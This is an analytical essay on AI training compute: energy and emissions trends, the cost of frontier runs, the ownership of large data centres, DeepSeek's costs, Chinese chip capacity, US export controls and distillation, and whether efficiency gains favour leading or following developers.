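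Efficiency can keep up with demand for years, as it did between 2010 and 2018, when the computing capacity of the world's data centres grew by 550% and their energy use by only 6%. This was partly because companies were moving work from their own underused servers to the cloud.

Efficiency did not keep up with demand at Google after 2022. The company used 43.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That was about 3.6 times as much as in 2019. The changes in the table come from that article, Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) and, for operational emissions, Brandt's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026).

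| Google, all operations | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | +37% (New Project Media: +39%) |
| Emissions from electricity | −3% |
| All operational emissions | −2% |
| Emissions from suppliers and other indirect sources | +25% |
| Total emissions | +18% |

These totals cover everything Google does, including search, YouTube, cloud customers and serving Gemini, so they don't directly show how training's energy use changed. If two fifths of machine learning's energy went to training, as Patterson reported, training used about 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours in 2020, or 4–6% of Google's total. For training to use no more energy than that in 2025, its share would have had to fall to 1.4–2.1%, which seems unlikely for a company training much larger models.

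Accounting probably explains much of the small fall in operational emissions, even though the fall looks like the predicted plateau. The carbon-free share of Google's electricity stayed roughly flat, so its use of other electricity must have grown about as fast as its total use. Google also signed contracts for a record 12 GW of clean energy, which can lower its reported emissions under the market-based method. The 2022 paper's figures exclude credit for such contracts by design.

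Total emissions rose mainly because of manufacturing, and Axios singles out chips and servers. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) calls this impact shifting, meaning that replacing hardware early cuts the electricity needed per computation but adds emissions and metal use in production. It finds that the impacts of training have kept growing despite efforts to cut carbon. Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing out of their calculations but warned that it was probably the bigger climate problem.

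Individual frontier runs are also moving in the opposite direction to the forecast. Training GPT-3 took 1.29 GWh, or about 550 tonnes of CO2 at the average carbon intensity used in the 2022 paper. The two published estimates of Grok 4's training emissions are 130 and 280 times that amount. xAI also used gas turbines, against the advice to train where electricity is clean. The forecast's condition has therefore not been met. The decade isn't over, but training energy shows no sign of levelling off.

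Developers have mostly used efficiency savings to train better models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). That month the laboratory credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, as the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Outsiders don't have figures for Gemini's training compute, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more of it.

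## Which organisations have the compute to pursue AGI

Google DeepMind and several of its competitors want to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A common argument holds that only a few organisations can seriously try:

1. Reaching AGI first takes as much compute as the largest training runs of the time.
2. That much compute costs billions of dollars and draws hundreds of megawatts.
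3. Few organisations can get both the money and the power.
4. Therefore, few organisations can compete to reach AGI first.

Efficiency could weaken this argument, because it lowers the cost of any given capability and might let smaller organisations in.

The link between AGI and compute is the least certain part of this assessment, since nobody knows how much compute AGI would take or whether current methods can reach it. The best evidence for the link is that, for years, larger training runs have produced better models. If AGI depends on a new idea instead, a small group might think of it first. But testing ideas also takes compute, often more than the final training run does, and once a small group publishes its idea, larger companies can use it too.

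### The rising cost of a frontier run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. Developers can reuse their chips after a run, so the researchers counted only the value the hardware loses in the meantime:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

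Chips lose value at a yearly rate of 0.32 as better ones appear. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server, loses about $1.10 of value an hour. Counting this loss and electricity, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million.

These costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If they kept growing at that rate after GPT-4, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth rates within that interval give a cost between $0.6 billion and $2.4 billion.

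Grok 4 is a rough check on the trend, which implies a cost of about $310 million for July 2025, when xAI released the model. Cottier and colleagues found that costs are about twice as high on average when chip-hours are priced at cloud rents, which would put Grok 4 at about $620 million. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours, which comes to $590 million at the $2.40 an hour that Newkirk and colleagues used. The close match is partly luck, because both the hours and the rent are uncertain.

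Even a run of that size costs less than a billion dollars, so most of the billions in the argument must be for other expenses. One is hardware, because a developer needs all the chips at once. The chips and servers for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. Another is research. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI implies about ten times.

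Energy made up only 2–6% of the development costs of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and two older models, while staff made up 29–49%, including equity. Cheaper electricity would therefore do little to help a new company enter the field, but getting more work out of each chip would make entry easier.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 and reached $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of that site's successor at $35.8 billion, five times as much 15 months later, although capital cost covers more than hardware.

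Few companies can spend at this level, and even the richest are close to spending all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% in early 2026, which is more than $400 billion a year in an economy of roughly $31 trillion.

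### Who owns the largest sites and who uses them

The companies that train models at the largest sites often don't own them. The table lists the four largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, along with Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

| Site | Owner | Users | Computer power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
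| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 MW |

Anthropic uses three of these five sites and owns none of them. In May 2026, it agreed to use all of Colossus 1's capacity, equal to about 276,000 H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). At 35% utilisation, about Meta's average for Llama 3.1 405B, the site could perform 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, so a company can rent enough compute for a frontier training run.

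Renting compute is still expensive. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, until May 2029, for about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites. That is $45 billion over three years, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. But Anthropic didn't have to raise the money for the chips in advance. Epoch AI's case study of the company concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

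Renting compute also makes Anthropic dependent on SpaceXAI, a competitor that trains its own Grok models at Colossus 2. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, which is shorter than many training runs.

Google, in contrast, designs its own chips, trains Gemini on them and supplies them to competitors. In November 2026 Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier laboratories, trading firms and universities. Some customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs.

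Google's competitors therefore benefit from much of its progress in chip efficiency. They don't get all of it, because Google DeepMind can prepare for each new chip earlier and a customer's own data centre may have a higher PUE. Google earns money from these sales and can spread the cost of designing each chip over more units. But when chips or power are scarce, selling TPUs to competitors leaves fewer for Google DeepMind.

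Google has no site in the table, but this is weak evidence of how much compute it has in total, since it can train one model across several sites. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that their data on TPUs are limited because Google publishes little about where it uses them.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

People who doubt that frontier AI requires billions of dollars often cite DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, training used 2.79 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

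The figure is plausible for the final run. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.79 million hours, this is 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or a third of the H800's 16-bit peak.

DeepSeek states in the report that the sum excludes its earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up 10–23% of research compute, as it did at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, all the compute would have cost about $25–58 million. The sum also excludes staff costs and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. A cluster of that size would cost nearly $100 million at Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost per chip for Colossus 1. These amounts are many times $5.6 million but far below $1 billion.

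DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. This was unusually fast, since Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, tenfold a year, would give only a 2.6-fold saving in five months. But two months after DeepSeek-V3, xAI released Grok 3, which took about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had shown that a company can match a recent model with far less compute, but not that it can train a more capable model than anyone else has that way.

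### Volunteer networks and universities

Organisations with much less money than DeepSeek can pool their chips over the internet. A volunteer network used a variant of DiLoCo to train a model as large as 72 billion parameters this way. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Grok 3 took more than 500 times as much compute.

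Finding enough chips is now a harder problem for such networks than slow connections, because DiLoCo sends so little data. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 33,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, which would cost $190 million to rent. Home computers can't easily supply that much compute, because each group in DiLoCo needs a copy of the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes before counting anything else that training has to store, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

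Public institutions used to have the largest machines. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 Colossus had over 50 times its performance. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% to 80% between those years, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year in performance and the leading public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of eight over six years.

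A university group can still do useful research. With $110,000, it could rent 64 H100s for a month at $2.40 per chip per hour. At 35% utilisation, the chips would perform 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a 22-billion-parameter model by the Chinchilla rule. The largest experiment in Google DeepMind's Mixture-of-Depths study used 10^20 FLOP, which the same chips could do in about 75 minutes.

The group couldn't test whether its results hold at the frontier, where a single training run takes at least 1,700 times as much compute as the group used in its whole month of work. Some improvements become more or less effective as models grow. Universities can therefore invent new methods and test them at smaller scales, but they depend on companies to find out whether those methods work at full scale.

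### Chinese data centres and domestic chips

Chinese companies have money and electricity but are short of advanced chips. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues collected in early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity and companies can rent machines in other countries.

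Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest known AI sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity. They counted the cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could support, and looked for signs of operation such as moving fans and water vapour. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that chips take four months to install.

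The site is estimated to have about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has the capacity of roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Huawei's chips also use more energy for the same computation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers in the operational buildings can draw 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs 0.85 kilowatts, so Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of capital cost per H100-equivalent differ by the same ratio, but both sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, so the cost estimates were probably derived from the power estimates and aren't separate evidence of what Huawei paid.

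Horinger is seven per cent of the size of the largest site, but that is still enough for a large training run. At 15–35% utilisation, the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese companies, it could perform 1.0–2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A developer using the whole site could therefore match the compute used to train many recent frontier models, but would have no capacity left there for experiments or for serving users. Epoch AI expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

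China's total supply of domestic chips is a tighter limit than the capacity of any one site. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they have the computing capacity of about 690,000 H100s, less than two thirds that of Colossus 2.

*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If each chip drew as much power as each of Horinger's, filling the site would take about 670,000 chips, nearly three quarters of all the 910Cs sold by March. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster with a newer Huawei chip, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. A Chinese site's power capacity is therefore a poor guide to its compute, at least until chip production catches up.

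Huawei could take a long time to catch up with Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. Huawei's main shortage at first is fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

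Software adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### American chip controls and distillation

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on those Western chips in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the treatment of some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker ships to American customers.

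The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such exports. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so three million of them would have more than four times the capacity of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026.

In November the bureau restricted another route. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which avoided the need to import them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a chip's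 speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's final training run used, and about a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

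Splitting a training run between sites may not avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres networked to work as a unit. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence.

The Chinese developer Moonshot is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it trains its Kimi models on rented chips abroad. If it loses access to those chips completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

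Z.ai's experience suggests that Chinese chips don't yet replace foreign ones. Its own site using Chinese chips is already partly running, but the new rule could still delay its next large model, GLM-5.5, until early 2027 or later.

Stronger safeguards against distillation have also slowed the development of GLM-5.5, one of the sources said. Chinese developers have trained on text written by American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now make this harder. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its model Claude to Moonshot. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company has since begun using models from Google and Meta instead.

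Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If each of the 23 million exchanges contained between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, they would total 23–230 billion tokens, at most 1.5% of the text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is far too little for distillation to replace pre-training, but the exchanges could be valuable in later training, where good examples of reasoning are expensive to produce. The delays reported at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that both distillation and rented chips mattered, although neither company has confirmed the reports.

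### Whether efficiency helps followers or leaders

Efficient training methods let developers with little compute reach capabilities that until recently only the leading developers had. But the leaders can use the same methods in larger training runs.

Suppose a leader always has k times as much compute as a follower, both increase their compute by a factor of g each year, and both use the same methods, which need s times less compute each year for the same result. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after:

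lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(g × s)

Suppose k is 14, the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, and g is 4.5, the middle of the range for frontier training compute. Without software progress, the follower would be 21 months behind. The lag falls to 12 months if s is 3, as in Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training, and to 8 months if s is 10. Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag, but at any moment the leader still has 14 times as much compute to use with the same methods.

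DeepSeek-V3 is the best evidence that companies behind the frontier can catch up quickly. A shortage of compute may also push them towards efficient designs. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. That is the company's own comparison, and a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train.

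Two of the model's assumptions may favor the follower too much. The first is that both companies use the same methods. Google publishes little about how it trains Gemini, so a leader may also have better software. The second is that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale, but the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule both appear to give larger gains in larger runs. This is the best evidence that efficiency favors whoever has the most compute, although every serious developer already uses both inventions.

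Looking for savings is also more worthwhile at larger scale. AlphaEvolve's 1% efficiency gain would save about $4.4 million in chip rent on a 100 MW run. On a 1 MW cluster it would save about $44,000, which might not cover the cost of finding the improvement. Large developers can therefore justify working on many small improvements that a university or start-up can't.

How much a lag of 8 to 21 months matters depends on what happens after the first company reaches AGI. If progress continues at its usual pace, several other organisations could follow within a year or two. But if the leader can use AGI to speed up its own research, its methods would improve faster than everyone else's. The lag would then grow, and an early advantage in compute could last.
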